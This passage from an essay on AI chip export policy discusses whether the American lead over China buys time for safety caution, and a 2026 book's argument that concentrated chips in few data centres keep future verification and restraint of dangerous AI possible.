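Some people care about the size of the American lead for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, and that they should therefore keep the lead as large as possible. On that view, renting a cluster in Johor to a Chinese company also reduces the time available for caution. Qian doubts that the argument sets a limit on how large the lead should be. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

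*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) raises a different concern about spreading chips, which applies whoever uses them. Governments that one day wanted to restrain dangerous AI would need to know where the chips are. This is possible now because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Chips that had spread widely could be very hard to find, especially smuggled ones with no paperwork.

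By this standard, how a partner receives its chips matters more than how many it gets. A million processors would be easy to locate on one guarded campus in Qatar, but might not be if they were spread among hundreds of small buyers. Barnett's plan also requires governments, including China's, to let others verify what they have. The Gulf licences make BIS one of the few bodies that could account for chips abroad, but only while it keeps asking for reports. The partners would also have to accept inspectors from more than one country.
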